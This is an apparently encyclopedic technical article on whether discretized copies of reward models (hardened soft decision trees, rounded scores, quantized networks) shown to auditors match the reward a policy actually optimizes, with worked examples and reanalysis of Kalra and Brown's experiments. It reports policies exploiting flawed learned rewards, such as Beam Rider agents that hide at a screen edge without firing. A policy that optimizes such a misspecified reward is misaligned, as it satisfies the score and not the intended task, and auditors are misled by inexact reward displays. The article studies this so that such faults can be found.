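# Whether a discretized reward model shown to auditors matches the one the policy optimizes

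## Learned rewards, their discretized copies and what the policy optimizes

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a situation or piece of text. Developers use these scores to train a second system, the policy, which chooses actions in an environment or writes responses to prompts. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so anyone who wants to know what a policy has learned to pursue has good reason to examine the reward model. But a reward model for text is usually a neural network with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading them.

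Auditors, whether inside or outside a company, may work with a simpler copy of the reward model: a short list of rules, a score on a coarse scale, or the same network stored with less numerical precision. These copies are all discretized, meaning they have a limited number of steps where the original has a near-continuum of values. An auditor's findings about the copy are useful only to the extent that they also hold for the reward model that trained the policy.

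### From comparisons to a score

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and asked them to pick the best of four texts instead. The more common format today is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled.

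To get from pairs to a number, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from the 1950s. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To do this, they minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression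 on score differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, called the margin. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the fit, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project used this freedom to shift the scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. An auditor therefore learns very little from a score of 4.2 without another response's score to compare it with.

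The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences depend only on the score difference and that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that both assumptions fail in practice. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models in the same project predicted the choices of labelers they had not been trained on with just under 70% accuracy. Many small margins therefore probably rest on weak evidence, and a slightly inexact copy can most easily reverse small margins.

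### From the score to the policy

Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient method. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the developer's code computes an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than some baseline, such as an average. The update moves the policy's parameters in the direction $A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The response becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the step grows with the size of the advantage. Ziegler's group and the InstructGPT team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

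Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the policy's own output. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Three responses with scores 2, 4 and 6 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This step is group normalization.

Best-of-n changes no parameters. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as drawing n independent responses to a prompt from the policy, scoring each with the reward model, and giving the user the one with the highest score. The sizes of the margins between scores don't matter, because the procedure uses only which response scored highest.

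### Three ways to make a copy

The first way to discretize a reward model is hardening. Some reward models, called relaxations, use a weighted average over discrete options instead of choosing one, so that they can be trained by gradient descent. Hardening keeps only the option with the largest weight. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and the chance of rain is 60%. The picnic's weighted value is 4. Hardening treats rain as certain, so the picnic's hardened value is 0. If a museum visit is worth 2 in any weather, the weighted reward ranks the picnic first and the hardened reward ranks the museum first. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, built rewards of this type as soft decision trees and trained policies on both the weighted and the hardened output. An auditor of such a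 system has to find out which output the developer used.

Rounding coarsens a reward model's output without changing the model. Letter grades do the same to percentages. Scores of 89 and 81 both become a B, while 79 becomes a C, although 81 is much closer to 79 than to 89. Merging scores can be a sensible correction. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question with several right answers, which asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −1.7 to Barbora Strýcová, who both won titles that year. Treating gaps smaller than 3 as ties removes this spurious difference from the rounded copy, but a policy that trains on the raw scores still gets a slightly higher reward for answering "Djokovic". An auditor shown only the rounded scores would see a tie and miss that difference.

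The third way, quantization, stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels. Each parameter changes only slightly, but the changes combine, and their effect on the model's scores is hard to predict. A quantized reward model is no easier to read than the original. Developers use quantization to reduce cost, since they often need to score many candidate responses. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and found that between 1.1% and 12.3% of their pairwise preferences changed, while accuracy on the benchmark in one case moved by only 0.03 percentage points.

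Of the three methods, only hardening and quantization can reverse the order of two responses. Rounding every score on one fixed scale can at most create ties. A flip is a pair of responses, such as the picnic and the museum, that the displayed reward (the discretized version people inspect) ranks in the opposite order from the reward that trained the policy.

### The last number before the update

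The copies discussed so far are of the reward model's output, but the policy is rarely trained on that output directly. Developers first shift and rescale the scores, cap extreme values and subtract penalties. The optimized reward is the final number these steps produce before the policy is updated.

Ziegler's group gives a clear early case. They first normalized the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the starting model. Then they trained the policy on a modified reward,

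$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It lowers the reward of responses that the policy now produces much more often than the starting model did, and one of its purposes is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

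The penalty can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose they score 2.0 and 1.8 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training has made the first much more common, so that its log ratio is 5 and the second's is 1, their optimized rewards are 1.5 and 1.7. An auditor with a perfect copy of the reward model would still name the wrong response as the one with the higher optimized reward. The penalty also depends on the current policy, so the optimized reward changes during training even though the reward model stays fixed.

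Methods differ in where they apply the penalty. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO usually includes it in the reward, GRPO adds it to the loss, and developers who train models to reason often switch it off. The penalty in GRPO still affects the gradient for each token, the word fragment from which a language model builds its text. In *DeepSeekMath*, the coefficient on that gradient is the advantage plus a term from the penalty. Implementations that work token by token typically apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over all the tokens, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the optimized reward for a single response is a series of numbers.

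Group normalization creates a further difference between the displayed reward and what the policy optimizes, because the effect of a score depends on the other scores in its group. In the group with scores 2, 4 and 6, the response that scored 6 has an advantage of 1.22, so the update makes it more likely. A response with the same score in a group with scores 6, 8 and 10 has an advantage of −1.22 and becomes less likely, though the displayed reward would be 6 in both cases. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences when all the scores in a group are close together.

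If a developer caps, or clips, scores at 5, responses that scored 6 and 9 get the same reward. PPO's own clipping, as Lambert describes it, applies to the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities and doesn't change the reward. Best-of-n doesn't update the policy, so the relevant comparison is between the displayed reward and the score used to pick the winning response, which is often the reward model's raw output.

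### Three senses of "matches"

A displayed reward can match an optimized one in its values, in its rankings, or in the policy that training on it produces. In this example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and for simplicity the policy trains on the scores in the first row, with no penalty.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized reward | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Doubled, plus one | 7 | 5 | −1 |
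| Stretched | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Pass or fail, threshold at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Equal values guarantee equal rankings, but the converse is false. The second and third rows keep the order A, B, C, although hardly any of their values match those in the first row.

Doubling every score and adding one doesn't change which policy is best. A policy that can choose freely still does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Choices among gambles also stay the same, because every expected score doubles and rises by one. Under GRPO, even the individual updates are identical, since subtracting the mean removes the added one and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of two. Researchers who measure the distance between two rewards therefore usually remove differences in shift and scale first.

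A KL penalty inside the reward complicates this. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, as Lambert's derivation shows. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy under the original scores answers A about 72% of the time and B about 27%. Under the doubled scores, the shares are 88% and 12%. Adding a constant to the scores still doesn't change the best policy, but multiplying them does unless the developer multiplies $\beta$ by the same factor.

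Two rewards that rank every pair of outcomes identically can also produce different policies. In an environment with chance, for example, one action might lead to B for certain and another to A or C with equal odds. Under the original scores, the first action is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. Under the stretched scores, the second is worth 5.5, and a policy trained on them will choose it. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it always compares finished responses with each other.

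Two rewards can also lead to the same policy while ranking answers differently. Swapping B and C leaves A first, so a policy that is free to choose any answer still picks A. The swap matters when A is unavailable, for instance when a best-of-2 draw contains only B and C. The pass-or-fail row contains no swap, but a policy that always answers B gets a perfect score on it while falling one point short of the best score under the reward used in training.

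All three senses concern the relation between two functions, which is separate from whether either function reflects what people want. The summarizing models that Ziergler's group trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers liked the results, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick check for accuracy. An accurate display of that reward would have shown a high score for copying, but someone would still have had to decide whether copying makes a good summary. Kalra and Brown use the term "silent misalignment" for a reward that depends on the wrong feature but still trains a policy that performs well under ordinary conditions. To find such a fault by reading a reward, an auditor first needs to know that the policy trained on that reward.

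## Hardening a reward built as a soft decision tree

A decision tree sorts its input with a series of tests. A tree that scores a balancing robot might test whether the robot leans more than 12 degrees, then test its speed, and give one fixed score to every situation that reaches the same endpoint, called a leaf. Anyone can trace a score back through the tests that led to it. But gradient descent can't train such a tree, because nudging a threshold usually changes no scores, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it.

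A soft decision tree replaces each yes-or-no test in an ordinary decision tree with a probability. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used such trees to classify images of handwritten digits. Kalra and Brown adapted the design to rewards. Their comparison of the soft reward with its hardened version is the most direct evidence of what hardening does to a reward.

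### From gates to a score

Each test in a soft tree is a gate. It multiplies the input $x$ by a list of learned weights $w_i$, adds a learned constant $b_i$, and turns the result into a probability of going left:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how sharply the gate switches between left and right. If the expression in the inner brackets is 0.1, the chance of going left is 52% with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 20$ and over 99.99% with $\beta = 100$. For Atari games, where the input is a stack of video frames, Kalra and Brown put a small image-processing layer in front of each gate and left $\beta$ out.

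The probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, written $P^\ell(x)$, is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. These probabilities sum to 1 over the leaves. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ gates.

Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the developer lists the permitted reward values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolated leaf, the developer supplies only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them. With limits of 0 and 3, a leaf that puts a quarter of its weight on the minimum and three quarters on the maximum is worth 2.25. In both cases $Q^\ell$ stands for the learned weights and $R$ for the developer's values, and the soft reward is a weighted sum over every leaf in the tree:

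$$r_{\text{soft}}(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,\big(Q^\ell \cdot R\big).$$

The training data are pairs of trajectories (sequences of states), with the better one in each pair labeled. Kalra and Brown added up the soft rewards along each trajectory and fitted the tree with the Bradley–Terry loss. The hard reward doesn't appear in that loss, so any accuracy it has is a by-product of fitting the soft reward.

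The hard reward uses only the leaf with the largest path probability. If that leaf is an interpolated leaf, it outputs its learned value. A class leaf is hardened a second time, because it outputs only its most probable class. Suppose a class leaf assigns probabilities of 45%, 5%, 10% and 40% to the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all the path probability reaches this leaf, the soft reward is the leaf's average, 1.45, but the hard reward is 0 because that is the most probable class.

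Hardening makes explanations much shorter. The soft reward of a depth-4 tree depends on 15 gates and 16 leaves, whereas the path to one leaf has four gates. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over the leaves made their classifier only marginally more accurate than using the top leaf. They used the top leaf from then on because explaining an average involves every gate. That trade was reasonable for a classifier, where usually only the winning class matters, but it is less obviously reasonable for a reward, because a policy gradient method responds to the size of the scores as well as their order.

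### Two leaves with a claim to be the right one

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways to pick a single leaf, which can select different leaves. One chooses the leaf with the greatest path probability, and the other walks down the tree, taking the more likely branch at each gate.

Suppose the root of a depth-2 tree sends an input right with probability 0.6. The gate on the right splits 0.55 to 0.45, and the gate on the left splits 0.95 to 0.05. The leaves on the right then have path probabilities of 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and those on the left have 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Taking the likelier branch at each gate leads to the leaf with probability 0.33, but the most probable leaf is on the left, with probability 0.38.

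If both leaves on the right are worth 1 and both on the left are worth 0, the soft reward is 0.6. The branch-by-branch reading gives 1, and Kalra and Brown's reading gives 0. An auditor who receives "the hardened tree" therefore needs to know which rule produced it. The top leaf's explanation is also slightly odd here, because its first step goes left at a gate that gave right the higher probability.

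This can happen only when no leaf has more than half the probability. If one leaf does, every branch on its path must also have a probability above one half, since a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, and both readings then give the same leaf.

### How far apart the soft and hard rewards can be

The same quantity, the probability of the top leaf, limits the distance between the soft and the hard reward. Write $v_\ell$ for the value of leaf $\ell$, and $P^*$ and $v^*$ for the path probability and value of the top leaf. Because the path probabilities add up to 1,

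$$r_{\text{soft}} - r_{\text{hard}} = \sum_\ell P^\ell v_\ell - v^* = \sum_{\ell \neq *} P^\ell\,(v_\ell - v^*).$$

The top leaf has dropped out of the last sum. The remaining probabilities add up to $1 - P^*$, and none of the differences can be larger than the range of the leaf values. So

$$|r_{\text{soft}}(x) - r_{\text{hard}}(x)| \le (1 - P^*(x))\,(v_{\max} - v_{\min}).$$

In the example with the undecided gate, the bound is 0.62 and the true difference is 0.6, so the bound can be nearly tight. The bound also grows quickly with depth, even when no gate is close to undecided. If each of four gates in a row gives its more likely branch a probability of 90%, the leaf at the end has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With leaf values from 0 to 9, the two rewards could differ by up to 3.1.

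The formula covers interpolated leaves. For class leaves, it also needs a term for the gap between the top leaf's average and its most probable class, which was 1.45 in the earlier example. Sharper gates don't reduce this gap.

If one input's hard reward exceeds another's by more than the sum of their two error bounds, the soft reward must rank them the same way. For whole trajectories, the bounds for all the states add up, so a guarantee soon becomes hard to get, although some of the errors may cancel in practice.

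An auditor can't tell how sharp a tree is from $\beta$ alone, because doubling every $w_i$ and $b_i$ has exactly the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Training can therefore sharpen a gate simply by enlarging its weights. Kalra and Brown don't report the value of $\beta$ they used, but even if they had, an auditor would need to look at the path probabilities.

### A tree that reverses a ranking

Suppose a tree rewards a vehicle based on its speed $x$, which is scaled from 0 to 1. Speeds below 0.5 are slow but acceptable and earn 0.8, speeds between 0.5 and 0.6 are ideal and earn 1.0, and speeds above 0.6 are dangerous and earn 0. The first gate sends the input to the faster leaves with probability $\sigma(\beta(x - 0.5))$, and the second then sends it to the ideal leaf with probability $\sigma(\beta(0.6 - x))$.

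With $\beta = 20$ and a speed of 0.2, the first gate puts almost all the weight on the slow leaf, and the soft reward is 0.80. At 0.55, in the middle of the ideal band, each gate gives the correct branch a probability of only 0.73. The ideal leaf gets 53% of the weight, the slow leaf 27% and the dangerous leaf 20%, so the soft reward is 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 1.0, or about 0.75. The hard rewards at the two speeds are 0.8 and 1.0, so hardening the tree reverses the soft tree's ranking, which put the slow speed above the ideal one.

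| β | Soft reward at 0.2 | Soft reward at 0.55 | Hard reward at 0.55 | Bound on the difference at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.689 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 28 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.800 | 0.871 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The soft ranking becomes correct once $\beta$ passes about 28. Let $p$ be the probability that each gate assigns to the correct branch at 0.55. The soft reward there is $0.8(1-p) + p^2$, which exceeds 0.8 when $p$ exceeds 0.8, and that requires $\beta > 20 \ln 4 \approx 27.7$. The bound guarantees the correct ranking only from a $\beta$ of about 43, because it allows for all the probability outside the correct leaf landing on the worst leaf.

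The more worrying problem for an auditor is that someone who had read only the hardened tree would predict the wrong speed for the policy. At $\beta = 20$ the soft reward peaks at about 0.85, at a speed of 0.48. A policy that trains on the soft reward and can choose its speed freely will settle there, just outside the band that the hardened tree marks as best, because going faster would put more weight on the dangerous leaf. The hardened tree gives a reward of 0.8 at a speed of 0.48, the same as for a vehicle that crawls, so it would not explain the policy's choice.

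Hardening distorts narrow bands most, because neighbouring leaves on both sides take probability from the leaf inside the band. If $\beta$ is below about 6.9, the ideal leaf, which has a reward of 1.0, isn't the most probable leaf at any speed, so the hardened tree never gives a reward above 0.8.

Raising $\beta$ from the start isn't a good solution, because it brings back the original problem with hard trees. At a speed of 0.2, the slope of the first gate is about 0.05 with $\beta = 20$ and about one hundred-billionth with $\beta = 100$, so an example at that speed would have practically no influence on the threshold. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) hardened tree policies rather than rewards. They began with soft gates and sharpened them gradually during training. This reduces the difference between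 the soft and hard outputs by the time of hardening, but a developer who does it for a reward still has to decide which output the policy trains on.

### CartPole and the reward that ignored the cart

Kalra and Brown's simplest test was CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The true reward was 1 for each step in which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise. They generated trajectories with a random policy, used the true reward to label 2,000 training pairs, and fitted a tree with three gates and four class leaves worth 0 or 1. Then they trained policies with PPO and scored them on the true reward over 200 steps.

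Policies trained on the soft reward averaged 190.9 out of 200 over ten random seeds, and those trained on the hard reward averaged 200.0. Hardening did no harm here, and the apparent improvement could easily be due to one unlucky run with the soft reward. The interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results, was 200 for both. Nine perfect runs and one that scored 109 would produce the soft reward's mean and a standard deviation close to the 28.1 that Kalra and Brown report.

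The tree was more informative than the scores. Because the reward had only two inputs, cart position and pole angle, Kalra and Brown could draw each gate as a heatmap. The gates responded mostly to the angle, and no gate had learned a boundary that kept the cart on the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so the labels taught the tree little about position. Watching the policy in ordinary CartPole would not reveal this misalignment.

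To expose the flaw, Kalra and Brown started the cart between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, right at the limit. Policies trained on the true reward still scored 172.0 there, while those trained on the soft tree scored 8.8 and those trained on the hard tree scored 7.7. A neural network reward fitted to the same data did little better, at 20.7, but its flaw showed up only after a policy had been trained on it. For this reason, they present reward trees as an "alignment debugger tool" on their project page.

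The finding still holds after hardening because the soft and hard rewards share the same gates, so an auditor can establish it for both by checking the gates once. If no gate responds to the cart's position, moving the cart changes no path probability, so it can't change the soft reward's weighted sum over the leaves or the hard reward's choice of the top leaf.

An auditor can't tell from the hard output alone that a feature plays no role in the reward, and has to check the gates. For example, a gate's probability of going right might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as the cart moves along the track, with a leaf worth 1 on the right and a leaf worth 0 on the left. The hard reward is 1 throughout, so it shows no effect of position. The soft reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which gives a policy trained on it a reason to move the cart.

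For Atari, Kalra and Brown sorted game states by how likely a gate was to send them left and examined the first and last, because they couldn't draw heatmaps over all possible screens. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens on which many bricks were already missing, and showed no sign of detecting the hit. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the tree gave a reward of 0 to states in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. Destroying a ship and losing a life both produce a yellow flash, and the tree had apparently associated the flash with losing a life. Many of the policies trained on the Beam Rider trees moved to one edge of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

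These faults are also in the gates, so hardening wouldn't remove them. But the method doesn't show the auditor the undecided states in the middle of a sequence, where the soft and hard rewards differ most. The gate is most decisive on the first and last states, and the two rewards are likely to be close there.

### Equal policies from unequal rewards

The gridworld experiments come closer to comparing the two rewards themselves. Each square shows an image of a handwritten digit, and the true reward for visiting it is the digit's value. The policy can move in four directions, but there is some chance that a move doesn't go as intended. Kalra and Brown used a 5 × 5 grid with the digits 0 to 3 and a tree of depth 2, and a 10 × 10 grid with the digits 0 to 9 and a tree of depth 4. An appendix adds a 5 × 5 grid with only 0s and 1s and a single gate. Kalra and Brown report each policy's return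 as a percentage of the best possible return under the true reward, averaged over 100 environments in the two larger tests. For these two tests, they also report how often the learned reward ranked the better trajectory higher in 25,000 held-out pairs.

| Digits | Leaf type | Return, soft | Return, hard | Pairs correct, soft | Pairs correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | class | 92.4% | 82.3% | – | – |
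| 0–1 | interpolated | 99.98% | 100% | – | – |
| 0–3 | class | 71.7% | 71.7% | 77.57% | 77.10% |
| 0–3 | interpolated | 98.1% | 95.3% | 96.49% | 94.10% |
| 0–9 | class | 79.6% | 79.6% | 72.71% | 68.46% |
| 0–9 | interpolated | 97.3% | 92.9% | 90.83% | 81.78% |

With interpolated leaves, hardening lowered return by 2.8 percentage points on the smaller multi-digit grid and by 4.4 on the larger one. A random policy gets under 8%, so both versions are good rewards by this measure, though the hard one is a little worse.

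With class leaves, the soft and hard returns are identical on both of these grids. Kalra and Brown attribute this on the smaller grid to gates that had learned probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that hardening hardly changed the rewards. The nearly equal accuracies fit that explanation. Hardening preserved the reward well here, but the reward was already poor. Kalra and Brown also found that its leaves had failed to specialize. The hard reward on this grid was always 0 or 3, so five steps could add up to only six different totals.

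On the larger grid, however, the class-leaf policies have the same return to the decimal place, although the soft reward gets 72.71% of the pairs right and the hard reward gets 68.46%. The two rewards must therefore disagree on at least 4.25% of the pairs. An auditor who compared only the returns would have concluded that the two rewards matched. Class leaves do not always give identical returns, since hardening them on the simplest grid lowers the return by ten points.

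The disagreement is larger for interpolated leaves on the larger grid. The soft reward is right on 90.83% of the pairs and the hard reward on 81.78%, so on at least 9.05% of them, or about 2,260 pairs, the soft reward picks the better trajectory and the hard reward ties the two or prefers the worse one. The total disagreement may well be higher, since there may also be pairs that only the hard reward gets right. It can't exceed 27.4%, the sum of their error rates (9.17% and 18.22%), because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. The two rewards therefore disagree on roughly a tenth to a quarter of the comparisons, even though the tree's policies lose only 4.4 points of return.

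These accuracy figures are the closest Kalra and Brown's experiments come to directly comparing the soft and hard rewards. But they measure each reward against the truth, not against the other, and they don't separate ties from flips. That distinction would matter to an auditor, because a tie shows that the displayed reward gives no ranking, while a flip gives a wrong one. Ties are likely to be common, since a hardened tree of depth 4 can give a state at most 16 different scores.

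### What the Atari results support

Kalra and Brown draw their main conclusion about the soft and hard outputs from Atari, the hardest of the tests. They report evidence that the soft output leads to the best performance. They also describe a tension between rewards that vary smoothly enough to guide a policy and rewards simple enough for people to interpret.

Kalra and Brown trained each tree on an existing set of preferences over game footage. Some gates used only one of their two branches. In the first Breakout tree, both lower gates did this, so only two of the four leaves were reachable. They therefore trained a second version with a penalty, taken from Frosst and Hinton, that pushes every gate to use both branches equally often on average. They then trained policies for 10 million steps with A2C, another policy gradient method, using ten seeds and 100 episodes for each. The table gives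 the true game scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game and tree | Mean, soft | Mean, hard | Interquartile mean, soft | Interquartile mean, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, no penalty | 20.2 (34.4) | 50.0 (105.3) | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Breakout, penalty | 83.5 (130.9) | 51.5 (100.6) | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Beam Rider, no penalty | 237.2 (322.2) | 189.4 (284.6) | 94.9 | 64.1 |
| Beam Rider, penalty | 39.9 (40.7) | 107.6 (288.2) | 30.2 | 7.6 |

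The statement is true in that a soft reward has the highest score in each game. But the soft output has the higher mean in only two of the four comparisons, and the hard output has it in the other two. The soft output has the higher interquartile mean in three. All eight standard deviations are larger than their means. If they describe the spread between seeds, each of the four differences in means is smaller than its standard error. In Breakout with the penalty, for example, the soft output's mean is 32 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is about 52.

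These results are at most weak evidence that soft rewards do better than hard ones. The interquartile means, which a few lucky runs can't dominate, lean towards soft rewards but give no usable estimate of the size of the effect. The gridworlds are better evidence, because interpolated leaves did worse after hardening in both of the larger tests.

Kalra and Brown suggest that hard rewards may have done badly on Atari because they were too sparse. This is plausible, since the hardened version of the first Breakout tree can output only two values, so the reward would often stay the same when a policy did slightly better. But the hard reward did better than the soft one on that tree.

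The penalty also doesn't push the soft and hard rewards closer together. A gate can satisfy it by sending half of the states firmly left and half firmly right, or by sending every state left with probability 0.5. Hardening changes almost nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second.

### The missing measurement

Kalra and Brown's main tables compare trained policies under the true reward. They don't measure the distance between the soft and hard rewards, and a policy's return is a poor proxy for it. The class leaves on the larger grid gave equal returns even though the rewards differed, and on Atari, chance alone might explain a twofold difference in returns. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several suitable measures, including EPIC, which removes differences that can't affect the best policy and then calculates how strongly the two rewards correlate.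 Applying one of these measures to a reward tree would require only the soft and hard outputs on a common set of states, without training a new policy.

No later study appears to have done this. Viswanathan and colleagues discretize rewards by grouping their scores and use no tree. Bewley's reward trees are hard from the start, so there is no soft version to compare them with. Later work on soft trees has mainly been on classifiers and policies, and some of it tries to make hardening unnecessary.

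*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) keeps the soft gates in the finished model and adds a training penalty that pushes each gate to rely on a few inputs. On a small wine dataset, the penalty reduced the average gate's use from the equivalent of 8.9 of the 13 inputs to 1.5, while accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. On images of digits, the average fell from 45.3 pixels to 9.1 and accuracy rose slightly. A reward of this type would have no discretization gap, because auditors would see the same tree that produced the scores. That tree could still be hard to read, since Yang's tree for the digits has 63 gates and all of them contribute to every output.

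## Gaps measured in other models that are relaxed for training

Researchers have measured the performance lost in hardening more often for policies and image classifiers than for reward models. Their results show how large the loss can be and what causes it, but they don't apply directly to reward models. A policy outputs an action and a classifier outputs a label, whereas a reward model outputs a number that matters only in comparison with other numbers.

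### From a weighted gate to a single threshold

A soft decision tree can serve as a policy if its leaves hold preferences over actions instead of reward values. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, show the root gate of such a tree for CartPole, the pole-balancing task that Kalra and Brown also used:

$$\sigma(-1.14\,s_0 - 0.30\,s_1 + 0.94\,s_2 + 0.11\,s_3 + 0.99).$$

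The inputs are the cart's position and velocity, then the pole's angle and angular velocity. Few people could say what this gate tests, so developers who want a readable tree reduce each gate to one feature and one threshold. Marton and colleagues take this step from earlier work by Silva and colleagues. The usual method keeps the input with the largest weight, drops the others, and puts the threshold where the gate would weight both branches equally. Position has the largest weight here, and $-1.14\,s_0 + 0.99$ is zero at 0.87, so the simplified gate tests whether the cart's position is below 0.87.

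Kalra and Brown use a milder hardening, which picks one leaf but doesn't change the weights in each gate. Suppose the cart is at 0.8 and moving right at speed 1, with the pole upright and still. The full expression is −0.22, so the soft gate gives the first branch a probability of 44%. The reduced gate takes that branch with certainty, because the cart's position of 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.87. Sharpening the soft gate before the reduction would increase this disagreement by pushing the 44% towards zero.

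The recipe is also sensitive to units. If the developer recorded position in hundredths of a unit, position's weight would shrink to 0.0114 and the pole's angle would have the largest weight. The same gate would then test whether the pole leans more than about 60 degrees to one side. An episode ends when the pole leans 12 degrees, so the result would never change.

### What the hardened policies lost

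Marton and colleagues trained soft trees with PPO for a million steps on five control tasks, reduced and hardened them, and averaged the returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. They compared the soft tree's validation return, which they had used to tune its settings, with the hardened tree's test return, so part of any drop could come from the move to new episodes. They also tested the soft trees without hardening them, so the two effects can be separated. Higher returns are better, and most of these tasks give penalties.

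| Task | Soft, validation | Soft, test | Hardened, test | Change without hardening | Change due to hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 0 | −372 |
| Acrobot | −89 | −77 | −205 | +12 | −128 |
| Lunar Lander | −91 | −124 | −221 | −33 | −97 |
| Mountain Car | −4 | −4 | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| Pendulum | −295 | −310 | −1343 | −15 | −1033 |

On Lunar Lander, about a quarter of the 130-point fall also appears in the soft tree, so hardening accounts for 97 points. On Acrobot, the soft tree did slightly better in the test than in validation, so the plain comparison understates the loss from hardening. Mountain Car is uninformative because the soft tree had not learned the task (a neural network scored 95). Hardening caused almost all of the large losses on CartPole and Pendulum.

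Soft trees could score well and still do badly once hardened. When Marton and colleagues replaced PPO with A2C, the soft trees again scored a perfect 500 on CartPole, but the hardened trees scored 11. The loss also varied with the task. Hardening cut the average return from 0.953 to 0.381 in a small gridworld with a lava field to cross, but only from 0.954 to 0.932 in another gridworld, DistShift. DistShift always has the same layout, and a tree that had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava could solve it, so a small loss there is weak evidence that the soft and hardened policies are alike.

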